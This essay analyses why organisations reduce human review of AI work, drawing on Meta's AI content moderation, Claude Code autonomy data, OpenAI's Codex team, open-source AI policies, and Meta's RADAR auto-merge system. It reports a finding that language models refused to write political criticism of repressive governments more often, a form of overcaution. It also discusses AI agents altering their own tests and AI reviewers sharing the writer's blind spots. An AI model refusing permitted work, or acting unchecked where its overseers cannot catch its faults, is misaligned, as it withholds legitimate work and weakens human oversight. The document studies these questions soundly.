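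In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that "skeleton teams" now ran moderation, after layoffs had cut some groups by half or two-thirds, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that one employee had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Another said it had become much harder to reach anyone who could help with a complicated case. Meta says people will continue to handle complicated cases, so the complaint matters even if the models do well on ordinary posts.

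### Are the models better than the moderators?

Meta says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people, on average, and find 10% more violations. In March it reported that one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It said another stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal people's login details, none of which a review team had caught. Meta also says its systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages.

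Meta also regularly reports its enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts it at just over 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram for that quarter. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% and 92% by the end of June 2026. YouTube's software had seemed to become less accurate when it worked alone in 2020, but these figures suggest that this did not happen at Meta.

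Precision, however, does not measure the violations that a system misses. For those, Meta uses prevalence, which stayed about the same for most types of content. Meta credits language models for a decrease in nudity on Facebook and blames world events for an increase in graphic violence on both platforms. Either explanation may be right, but the way Meta measures prevalence was changing too. In March, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) said that AI would help to measure prevalence in later reports. If similar models decide what to remove and help to estimate what remains, they may miss the same posts in both tasks.

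The employees' complaint that the models miss nuance, especially outside English, does not necessarily contradict Meta's average. Suppose moderators make 90 mistakes in English and ten in Urdu, while the models make 67 and 20. The total falls by 13%, from 100 to 87, but mistakes in Urdu double. Only a breakdown by language and type of content would show whether something similar has happened, and Meta has given a single average.

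Within days of the announcement, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board asked for something close to that breakdown. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the potential gains, including fewer wrongful removals and less exposure of moderators to disturbing material, but warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They urged Meta to have its systems independently assessed and to publish tests of how they perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

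In July the Board also reported that when it asked popular language models to write political criticism, they refused more than twice as often if the target was a repressive government, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026). Refusing to write criticism is different from removing it, so this does not prove that Meta's moderation has the same bias, but it is a good reason to test for it.

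Some outside evidence also points to more wrongful removals, but it is hard to interpret. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times the earlier rate. The group counts only cases it learns about, and more people may have reported them as it became better known. Some of the accounts may also have broken the rules. Meta denies any political bias and points out that users can appeal.

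### Scarcity, cost or better models?

Human review of social media has always been scarce. Meta's users produce hundreds of billions of posts and comments every quarter. Reviewing 200 billion of them in that time, at ten seconds each, would take about 1.1 million full-time moderators. No platform could employ that many, so software has to make most of the decisions. But this was also true in 2024, so it can't explain why Meta reduced its number of human moderators in 2026.

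A shortage is a good explanation for a shift to automated moderation only if the company wanted more human review than it could get. YouTube and Facebook were in that position in 2020, and both were bringing reviewers back by that summer or autumn. Meta later gave up reviewers it already had when it ended a contract in Barcelona, after which its contractor Telus laid off 2,062 people in 2025 (The Straits Times, *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs*, 2026). They had reviewed posts in Spanish, Catalan, French, Dutch, Hebrew and Portuguese.

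Those layoffs came before the March announcement, so AI may not have been the main reason for them. Meta had decided in January 2025 to allow more speech, and a platform that enforces fewer rules needs fewer moderators. A Spanish union that is suing both companies says the layoffs were retaliation, since more than half of the workers had taken legal action over pay. The companies say the reasons were economic.

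Cost very probably matters. The Financial Times' sources say that automation will save Meta billions of dollars and help pay for its investment in AI, which Meta denies. In spring 2026 the company also cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). In July 2026 TikTok announced plans to cut 667 jobs in Ireland, mostly in the department responsible for moderation and safety. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that the platforms are also moving some of the work to cheaper countries, which saves money without any improvement in AI.

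Better models probably matter too, because they make the saving possible. YouTube could have saved money in 2020 by keeping its reviewers at home, but its software was making too many mistakes. If Meta's figures are right, it now gives up less accuracy when it cuts moderators. But better models alone didn't require such deep cuts, since Meta could have kept more moderators to check the cases in which the models were least certain.

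Whatever the motive, the cuts can create a shortage. The moderators who were at home in 2020 could return, but Meta would now have to hire and train new ones. It may also need human reviewers to keep its models accurate, because it trained the models partly on reviewers' decisions in appeals. If slang changes or a conflict breaks out, the company will have fewer people to notice the models' mistakes and fewer recent human decisions to use in correcting them.

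## Is the shortage the cause, or are trust, cost and better models?

Cost and better models explain Meta's cuts to its moderators at least as well as a shortage does. The causes are just as hard to separate with coding agents. A team may stop checking an agent because nobody has time, because people have come to trust it, because checking costs too much, or because the agent now makes fewer mistakes. Hiring reviewers will help only if the team lacks them. The best evidence that a shortage is the cause comes from organisations that gave it as their reason. But other organisations with the same shortage restricted AI instead, so a shortage doesn't determine whether AI gets more autonomy.

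### What each explanation predicts

A review is worth its cost to a team when:

> chance of a fault × catch rate × cost of a fault to the team > cost of the review

Suppose one change in 100 has a serious fault, a review catches 70% of such faults, and each one that gets through costs the team $20,000. A review then saves $140 on average and takes $50 of a reviewer's time. In a shortage, the team would spend the $50 but has no reviewer free. If the cause is instead trust, cost or better models, the team thinks the review isn't worth the money. With a better model, the chance of a serious fault might fall to one in 1,000, and a review would save only $14. A team that trusts its agent believes, rightly or wrongly, that the chance is this low.

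In the short run, a team often can't fix a shortage of reviewers by paying more, because a good reviewer has to know the code already. So the shortage is often more than the high price an economist might take it for.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Shortage | Checking falls as each reviewer's load rises, and recovers when the team gains reviewers |
| Trust | Checking falls as a person gains experience with the agent, even if their workload is light |
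| Cost | Organisations cut reviewers, or decline to hire them, when they could have had more |
| Better models | Checking falls soon after a better model comes out, in busy and quiet teams alike |

These predictions are hard to test separately because the heaviest users of agents tend to have the most work to check, the most experience and the newest models.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

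Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code when it still asked for permission by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

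Fatigue could explain the rise in automatic approval, since someone who has answered thousands of prompts has good reason to want fewer. It doesn't obviously explain the interruptions, although a person tired of prompts can still watch the screen. Trust alone doesn't easily explain them either, because people who trusted the agent more should interrupt it less. Anthropic favors the explanation that people change how they supervise, from approving each step to watching for when the agent needs redirecting.

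The increase in interruptions may not mean more supervision, though that reading is plausible. New users can redirect the agent by refusing a prompt, but users who have switched prompts off have to interrupt it, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refused prompts. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The most common reasons for interrupting were to supply technical context or corrections (32%) and to stop an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). People were mostly steering the work, which is useful but does not show how many dangerous actions they would have caught.

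The comparison by experience covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. These people had the most practice, but they also had the most prompts to answer and may have been keener on automation from the start. The data can't separate these influences.

Anthropic also measured how long the agent worked before stopping. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but the longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. The increase was smooth across model releases. If better models alone had caused it, we would expect a jump at each release, although people may need weeks to discover what a new model can do. The longest turns shortened somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled, so the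 trend may depend as much on who was using the product as on what they allowed the agent to do.

Some of Anthropic's other figures support better models as the explanation. Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff had less to correct, which a shortage of reviewers is unlikely to explain.

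The study's best support for the shortage explanation comes from agents that Anthropic's customers built. People were involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, which is a shortage of attention within a single task. But it also suggests that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom anyway. The percentages are upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

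### A team that named the shortage

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), a more direct account from OpenAI, describes a team that spent five months building an internal product without writing any code by hand. Three engineers, later seven, directed Codex, which produced about a million lines in roughly 1,500 pull requests. As the output grew, the bottleneck became "human QA capacity", meaning the time people had to test the product. The team gave Codex access to the running application and its logs so it could test its own work, and handed almost all code review to other agents. People may review a pull request but don't have to, and agents often merge their own.

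The team's clean-up work changed in the same way. Engineers spent every Friday tidying poor AI-written code until there was too much for them to keep up with. Agents now look for the problems and propose fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that merging with so few checks would be irresponsible for a team with low output. He took part in the decision to work this way, and his reasoning is close to the shortage explanation.

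However, the team created its own shortage of reviewers. It banned handwritten code to force itself to find ways of working many times faster. The average pull request added about 670 lines, so an engineer responsible for 3.5 a day would have had about 2,300 lines to read, which takes nearly five hours at 500 lines an hour. The team could probably have read everything, but only by giving up much of the speed it had chosen to aim for.

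Mistakes also did relatively little harm, because the users were OpenAI employees and a few outside testers. OpenAI sells Codex, so it may prefer to describe human attention as the limit on what Codex can do. YouTube's account of 2020 is weaker evidence about agents than the Codex account, but it is better evidence about cause, because the pandemic imposed YouTube's shortage of reviewers from outside.

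### Projects that restricted AI instead

Open-source maintainers describe the same shortage but have often drawn the opposite conclusion. Anyone can send a pull request to an open-source project, and its maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide what to merge. In January 2026 the terminal program Ghostty began closing outsiders' AI-generated pull requests unless they addressed an issue that the maintainers had already accepted. Its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, explained in *Updated AI usage policy for contributions* (mitchellh, 2026) that the effort of writing a contribution used to limit the number of bad ones, and that agents had removed that limit. He estimated that bad contributions had increased by a factor of ten or more.

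Other projects reason similarly. The maintainers of webpack, a tool for packaging web code, say they require a human to stay involved because reviewing takes time and energy. Hanakai's *AI contribution policy* bars agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval, and automated reviewers whose comments no person has read. The drawing tool tldraw began closing all outside pull requests automatically, according to codenote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*.

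At curl, the shortage of reviewers got worse as AI improved. curl is a data-transfer program with billions of installations, and outsiders report possible security flaws in it. By early 2026 it was receiving so many worthless AI-written reports that it stopped paying rewards for reports. From March most reports were very good, but they arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, according to *High-Quality Chaos*, by curl's lead developer (Stenberg, 2026). Each report takes hours or days to assess, and the better ones take longer, according to the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). For several days in October, about ten new reports arrived each day, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Even at four hours each, ten reports a day would keep five people busy full time.

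curl waited, limited the inflow and looked for more reviewers. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July, except from customers with support contracts, as Stenberg (2026) had announced in *curl summer of bliss*. In October it limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, after a steep rise in AI-assisted ones. It also moved all but the most serious vulnerability reports into public view, a change that Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, calls "entirely triggered" by the flood of reports. Anyone can now help to assess them, and *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) invites people to do so. curl gave up some protection, since attackers can read about a minor flaw before the project fixes it. But no agent gained the power to change curl's code unreviewed.

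Amazon may be a commercial example, though the company disputes it. Its shopping site had four serious incidents in one week of March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, had written a briefing note about them. The note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off for any AI-assisted change. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it requires no such sign-off, and in its own statement it calls reports of new approval requirements false. The statement also says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice from an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code.

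Documents obtained by CNBC and cited by Roytburg offer some evidence of a milder tightening. In them, Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Outages, rather than a review queue, seem to have prompted whatever Amazon did. A sign-off rule would have added to the load on senior engineers at a company that had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October. The senior-approval rule that an engineer described to Chen and Stratton, which followed outages, is a less disputed example of a company choosing more review when review was already under strain.

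### Why the same shortage had opposite effects

One likely reason is who bears the consequences of a mistake. A stranger who sends Ghostty a bad change loses almost nothing, while the maintainers have to read it and, if they merge it, deal with any problems it causes. Ghostty's *AI Usage Policy* says careless contributions put "the burden of validation on the maintainer". On OpenAI's team, the people who requested the code were also responsible for the product and could have it fixed quickly. Ghostty exempts its own maintainers from the restrictions because they have shown good judgement. Trust therefore matters even where a shortage prompted the rule, because it determines whose work the rule covers.

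Reviewers also differ in how freely they can refuse work. A maintainer can reject a stranger's pull request more freely than an employee can reject a colleague's, particularly at a company like the one that He and colleagues studied, where the chief technology officer wanted twice as many merges. But even a maintainer can't refuse everything. Stenberg (2026) argues in *ignore the slop* that disregarding real vulnerabilities because AI found them would betray curl's users. Some of curl's developers also sell support contracts that promise secure releases. So curl could postpone the reports for a month but not refuse them permanently.

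These cases are few, and they probably make restriction look more common than it is. Projects that restrict AI have to publish the rule so that contributors know about it, while teams that start reviewing less carefully have no reason to tell anyone.

### The economic argument that checking is the limit

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the shortage explanation to the whole economy. In their theory, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, so it can't fall nearly as fast. Growth is then limited by how much people can verify, not by how much machines can do. The two costs divide work into four zones:

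| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

As automation gets cheaper, work moves from the bottom row to the top. Some of it enters the runaway risk zone, where agents can do the task but checking it is too expensive. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will deploy agents there anyway, and that doing so is "privately rational" because a firm keeps the gains while other people bear much of the risk.

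In the earlier example, a $50 review that saves $140 is worthwhile if the firm bears the whole loss from a fault. If customers and the public bear three-quarters of it, the review saves the firm only $35, so skipping it is more profitable. Each skipped review leaves society $90 worse off on average. The firm would make the same choice even if reviewers were idle, so this part of the theory is about cost rather than a shortage. Making the firm pay for the damage would change its decision, which is why Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules.

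The theory's assumption that verification remains a lot of work is only partly right. OpenAI's agents can record one video of a bug and another of the working fix, which should be quicker for a person to check than the code. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's scanning service examined curl in November, it sent a way to reproduce each flaw and, in many cases, a suggested repair. But the service sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs in one email. The total work of checking can grow even as each item gets easier to check, and the theory requires only that checking gets easier more slowly than producing does.

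The assumption that others bear the losses holds in fewer cases. If Amazon's shop goes down, Amazon loses the sales, and if a bad change enters Ghostty, its maintainers have to deal with it. Under the theory, people who decide on review have a reason to keep checking when they bear the loss themselves. The open-source restrictions therefore fit the theory's mechanism, even though they contradict its forecast.

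The assumption that competition will push firms to skip review has the most evidence against it so far. Catalini told MIT Sloan that calls to limit AI to assisting people are unlikely to hold, given the competitive pressure to deploy it. Open-source projects are a weak test of this, because most have few sales to lose. But the firms that Chen and Stratton studied do compete, and on average they moved labour into review. That may change if rivals that skip review grow faster without visible harm.

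Catalini and colleagues also expect the shortage to worsen. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing routine tasks, and if agents take over those tasks, fewer people will become expert reviewers. This worry is reasonable, but the effect would take years to appear, so a few months of data on review queues can't confirm it.

### How hidden the changes were

Some organisations announced that they were checking less, while at others the change happened without any decision. The cases so far fall into three groups:

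| How the change came about | Examples | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Someone announced it | YouTube's removals in 2020, auto mode as the default, OpenAI's Codex team | A dated statement, usually with reasons |
| Individual users set it | Rules that allow any Python program, sessions with full auto-approval | Settings and logs, which an employer may never inspect |
| Nobody decided it | The growth in silent approvals at the company He and colleagues studied, recruiters glancing at low scores | Only a measurable change in the reviewing itself |

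Even when a change is announced, the people it affects may not have chosen it, as with the teams that got auto mode by default. Lopopolo published his account after the team had already moved review to agents "over time", so that change may have been announced only in hindsight.

Whether a user's change to a setting counts as undeclared depends on who the user works for. A freelancer who lets an agent run freely has broken no rule, but a developer at a bank who does the same may have removed a control that the bank still reports to its regulator.

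The changes that nobody decided on matter most to the claim about reviewer shortages, but they are the hardest to explain because nobody recorded a reason for them. The best evidence that a shortage was the cause therefore comes from organisations that announced what they were doing, and the cause is uncertain in the places with the best evidence of undeclared change. The company that He and colleagues studied comes closest to providing both kinds of evidence, since silent approvals and unreviewed merges grew there as the load on each reviewer doubled.

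### What data would separate the explanations

Researchers would need to know how busy people were when they stopped checking. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code records with GitHub measures of output, so it can relate how long agents run to what their users produce. Such a dataset could test the shortage explanation directly if it also included the length of the review queue on the day each person loosened their settings, and if it followed the same people for months. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 sessions, but they come from some 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two sessions each.

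Timing could also help distinguish these causes. If a shortage is the cause, unreviewed merges should rise when a reviewer goes on leave and fall when they return. If trust is the cause, we would expect people to loosen their settings after a run of successes and tighten them when they switch to an unfamiliar agent. If better models are the cause, autonomy should increase within weeks of a new release, whatever the size of the review queue. A change caused by cost is more likely to follow a budget decision.

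curl's July closure was a small experiment of this kind. With no vulnerability reports to assess, the maintainers went back to reviewing pull requests that had been waiting, as Stenberg (2026) recounts in *What the bliss taught us*. That suggests they had wanted to review more and lacked the time. The result isn't clean, because they also took holidays and the overall queue grew during the month.

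A company with a few dozen teams could run a better experiment by giving half of them, chosen at random, extra reviewer hours for three months, while every team kept the same agents and targets. If the teams with extra hours checked a larger share of their agents' work and caught more faults, a shortage of reviewers had been limiting how much they checked. If they spent the hours writing more code instead, they had not wanted more review.

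## Can risk scoring decide what a person must see?

An organisation that can't get more reviewer hours can still choose what its reviewers look at. If a score reliably separates risky work from harmless work, people can review the risky work and let the rest through. Meta does this with its own code on a very large scale, and reports that the changes its system handles rarely cause trouble. That is encouraging, but the system picks changes that were unlikely to cause trouble anyway. A randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden gives much better evidence that a risk score can safely save experts' time. But the score in that trial decided only whether one or two radiologists read each examination, so a person still saw every one.

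### Why Meta built its system

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that within a year, the average length of a code change merged by a person at Meta grew by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, these figures suggest each developer was producing about three times as much code for colleagues to check. Adams and colleagues attribute over 80% of the rise in the number of changes to AI agents. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

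Meta responded with RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review; "diff" is Meta's word for a pull request), which merges many low-risk changes without human review and sends the others to people. Meta gave the shortage of reviewers as its reason, so RADAR is another case where a company openly attributes more autonomy to a shortage. Speed was also a goal, since Meta judged the system partly by how quickly changes got through.

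RADAR relies on a risk score that Meta originally used to hold back dangerous code changes. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes training models on past changes that had caused severe incidents. In the current version, a language model predicts 1 if a change will cause an incident and 0 if it won't, and the score is the probability it gives to 1. Some teams used to freeze their code during sensitive periods such as holiday shopping, and the score allowed them to let low-risk changes through. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) reports that during one event in 2024, developers merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with minimal harm.

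### The route of one agent-written change

Suppose an AI agent at Meta deletes unused code. It follows a runbook, a prepared set of instructions for one kind of job. It writes the change in a sandbox, runs checks on it and submits it.

RADAR first checks the runbook's record over the previous 60 days. The runbook's changes must have caused no production incidents, people must have reverted or rejected few of them, and enough must have merged for the record to be informative. Meta permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive code. It also excludes any with "test" in the name, so that agents can't alter the tests unsupervised. Each runbook has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes.

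Next, fixed rules exclude open-source code, code covered by US financial-reporting law and anything that needs an additional approval. The change must then score below a percentile threshold. At a threshold of P20, only the 20% of changes with the lowest risk scores qualify.

A separate AI reviewer then reads the code and sorts every part of the change into categories. Removing dead code or adding a test counts as safe, while a logic error or a security weakness counts as a risk. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person. To approve the change, the AI reviewer must find only safe categories, with confidence of at least 8 out of 10. This review adds less protection if the AI reviewer tends to miss the same faults as the agent that wrote the code.

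If the change also passes its automated tests, it merges after a set period unless a person rejects it first. Because the change doesn't need a person's approval, as it would in ordinary review, a shortage of reviewers no longer slows the agent down. The delay provides oversight only if someone looks at the change, and Adams and colleagues do not report how often people used the delay to stop one.

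The default thresholds depend on where the change came from:

| Source of the change | Must be among the | Human review if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script that people approved in advance | No risk threshold | None |
| Agent runbook on an approved list | Safest 50% | None, though a person can object before it merges |
| Other runbooks and AI agents | Safest 20% | None, though a person can object before it merges |
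| Human author | Safest 5% | After merging, or none |

RADAR assesses changes written by humans in two steps. A change that passes the first can merge immediately, with a colleague reviewing it later. If the change also meets the stricter criteria in the second step, RADAR waives the later review. The author can still choose to wait for a human reviewer. To qualify, authors must have a suitable role or a recent history of contributions, and must belong to a team that is on call to fix problems.

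An agent can merge changes much further up the risk ranking than a person can. This is because a runbook does one narrow job over and over, so its record is a better guide to its next change than a developer's record is to theirs.

Even so, 60 days without an incident may not prove much. Suppose a runbook merges ten changes a day and one in 1,000 causes an incident. It would have a 55% chance of merging 600 changes over those 60 days without causing one. If Meta then raised the cap to 2,000 changes a day, the runbook would cause about two incidents a day until someone stopped it. The cap therefore matters as much as the record, because it limits the damage a runbook can do before anyone discovers its true error rate.

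The record also becomes less informative once a runbook qualifies, because people can reject only the changes they review. When changes start merging without review, the rejection rate will tend to fall even if their quality has not improved.

Organisations within Meta can set their own thresholds. One, which Adams and colleagues call OrgA, loosened its threshold for agents so much that the risk score effectively stopped mattering, and relied on the AI reviewer instead. Elsewhere, they report that OrgA used the 50% and 20% thresholds, so the looser setting may have applied to only some of its agents.

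### Why the low failure rates are weak evidence

When Adams and colleagues wrote their paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes, merged 331,720 of them, and reached 25,000 reviews a day. They report that developers reverted its changes at a third the rate of other changes, and that its changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate.

A large gap in incident rates would appear even if RADAR's reviewing did nothing, because its changes were less risky to begin with. Adams and colleagues say that the risk score can catch, for example, 60% of incident-causing changes by flagging the riskiest 10%. If 100,000 changes caused 100 incidents, the riskiest 10,000 would cause 60 and the other 90,000 would cause 40. Sorting alone would make the unflagged group's incident rate less than one-thirteenth of the flagged group's. RADAR sorts further by excluding sensitive code, unproven runbooks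 and anything its AI reviewer marks as suspicious.

Meta needs to know how often the same changes would have caused incidents if people had reviewed them. Suppose the changes RADAR handles cause two incidents per 100,000 without human review and would have caused one with it, while other changes cause 100 per 100,000. RADAR would then have doubled the incidents among the changes it handles, but Meta would still find that they cause incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes.

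Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes to RADAR at random. As evidence of how human review would have compared, they report that experts examined the incidents and, as a footnote seems to mean, judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. That is reassuring, but the experts worked at the company that built the system and made this judgement in hindsight.

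The rates also divide by all the changes RADAR reviewed, although more than a third of those did not merge through RADAR. If the reverts and incidents came only from changes RADAR merged, and the rates for other changes count only merged ones, then RADAR's merged changes would have just over half the revert rate of other changes and about one thirty-first of the incident rate. The advantage would still be large, but it would still come partly from selection.

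Adams and colleagues also say that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, takes this to mean that changes closed 3.3 times as fast, a reduction of about 70%. If it means that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer than RADAR's, the reduction would be 77%. Either reduction is plausible for a system that removes the wait for a human reviewer, though here too RADAR's changes may have been simpler.

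Meta could run a randomised test, because it has already run one on the riskiest changes. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues took more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5% and randomly chose some to get an extra reviewer. Code authors who tried to merge one of these without an expert's approval saw a warning, which they could override by giving a reason. These changes drew more comments and revisions, and the share that ended up below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%. Review took only 0.45% longer. The trial used the risk score as its outcome, so it doesn't prove that the extra reviewers prevented incidents.

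A similar trial of RADAR would send a random half of the changes it approves to a human reviewer. Incidents may be too rare to be a useful measure. If human review cut them from two to one per 100,000 changes, Meta would need over four million changes to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The trial could instead measure reverts, which are more common, and count the faults that reviewers find in changes RADAR had approved.

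### What happened when Meta loosened the threshold

At one point Meta moved its risk-score threshold from the 25th percentile to the 50th. Where the new threshold applied, the safest half of changes could pass the risk check, instead of the safest quarter. This gave agents more autonomy even though they were no more capable, since some changes that had needed a person could now merge without one.

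After the move, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues give no approval rate from before, so the size of the increase is unknown. They conclude that safety did not suffer, but the failure rates they cite cover all 535,290 changes, including those from before the move. The average could therefore stay low even if the newly admitted changes fail more often. For example, if the safest quarter causes one incident per 100,000 changes and the next quarter causes five, the average is three, still far below a rate of 100 for other changes.

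A percentile is also a relative measure. Suppose agents began to write riskier code, and every change became twice as likely to cause an incident. If Meta recalculated the percentiles, half of all changes would still count as the safest half, and RADAR would let through as many as before, at twice the risk. A fixed limit on predicted risk would instead send more changes to people, who might not have time to review them.

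Growth in volume can also force a company to raise the threshold. With 100 changes a day and a threshold of P50, people have to review 50. If the volume doubles, the threshold has to rise to P75 to keep the number of reviews at 50, and if it doubles again, the threshold has to reach P87.5. A company that relies on triage but never adds reviewers will have to keep raising its threshold as output grows, whether or not the additional changes are safe. Meta hasn't said that this is why it moved to P50, but its reviewers were falling behind.

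### A randomised trial of triage in Sweden

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but many countries have too few breast radiologists. In the Swedish trial, software gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

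*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026), published in *The Lancet*, reports the final results. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The figures for workload and cancers found at screening come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The interval cancer counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

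| | AI triage | Two readers for all |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues assumed a pace of 50 readings an hour in their interim report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. At that pace, the triage saved about 970 hours of reading.

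The researchers decided in advance to accept AI triage if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore showed that triage met the limit, but not that it reduced interval cancers.

Women were randomly assigned to software triage, so the two groups should have had nearly the same number of cancers at the start. At Meta, the risk score helped determine which changes RADAR handled, so the two groups of changes differed from the start. Interval cancers are also a good measure of what the screening missed, because they tend to come to light whether or not a radiologist noticed anything, while a fault in code can stay hidden for years.

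The Swedish researchers also kept a person looking at the examinations that the software considered safe. Lång and colleagues could therefore report what radiologists found at each level of risk among the first 40,000 women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |

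The score separated the groups very well. Clearing every examination that scored below 8 without a human reading would have spared radiologists three-quarters of the examinations and missed six of the 244 cancers they found. Whether that is acceptable is a value judgment, but the number of missed cancers is known. Meta has not published a comparable count of the faults that people would find in the changes RADAR approves.

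Lång and colleagues deliberately let the radiologists know each examination's risk score. As described earlier, people who expect few targets need stronger evidence before they report one. The researchers hoped this tendency would lead radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk examinations and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. In the interim results, the rate of false alarms was the same in both groups.

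The trial has limits as evidence for triage. On examinations scoring 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, so radiologists may have found the additional cancers more because of the marks than because of how the score divided the work. All the reading took place at one centre, and experienced radiologists did most of it. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

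The software never cleared a woman by itself. Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI. Going from two readers to one still leaves a person who can catch the software's mistakes, whereas RADAR often removes the only reviewer.

A Spanish study of 31,301 women came closer to what Meta does. Allegretto (2026) reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AI strategy treated low-risk examinations as normal with no human reading, while two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Every examination also went through standard double reading, so the researchers could compare both strategies on the same women. The AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But it called 14.8% more women back for further tests, more than the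 study's own standard allowed, according to the abstract on cancer.fr (2026).

These results make it plausible that a machine can safely clear some work alone. They don't transfer directly to code, because a code change can fail in ways that no earlier change did, while anyone reading a mammogram is looking for much the same thing every time.

### Did most changes ever need a reviewer?

Houck, of the developer-productivity company DX, argues that besides finding faults, code review spreads knowledge, teaches junior engineers and gives a team shared ownership of its code. If a machine takes over the reviewing, it may still find the faults, but fewer people will understand the system. He accepts that AI can handle routine checks and praises RADAR for having clear rules about which changes qualify. He also thinks teams have caused much of the overload themselves by submitting large, poorly explained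 changes. He cites a 2016 Microsoft study in which only 26% of developers said they always described their changes in detail.

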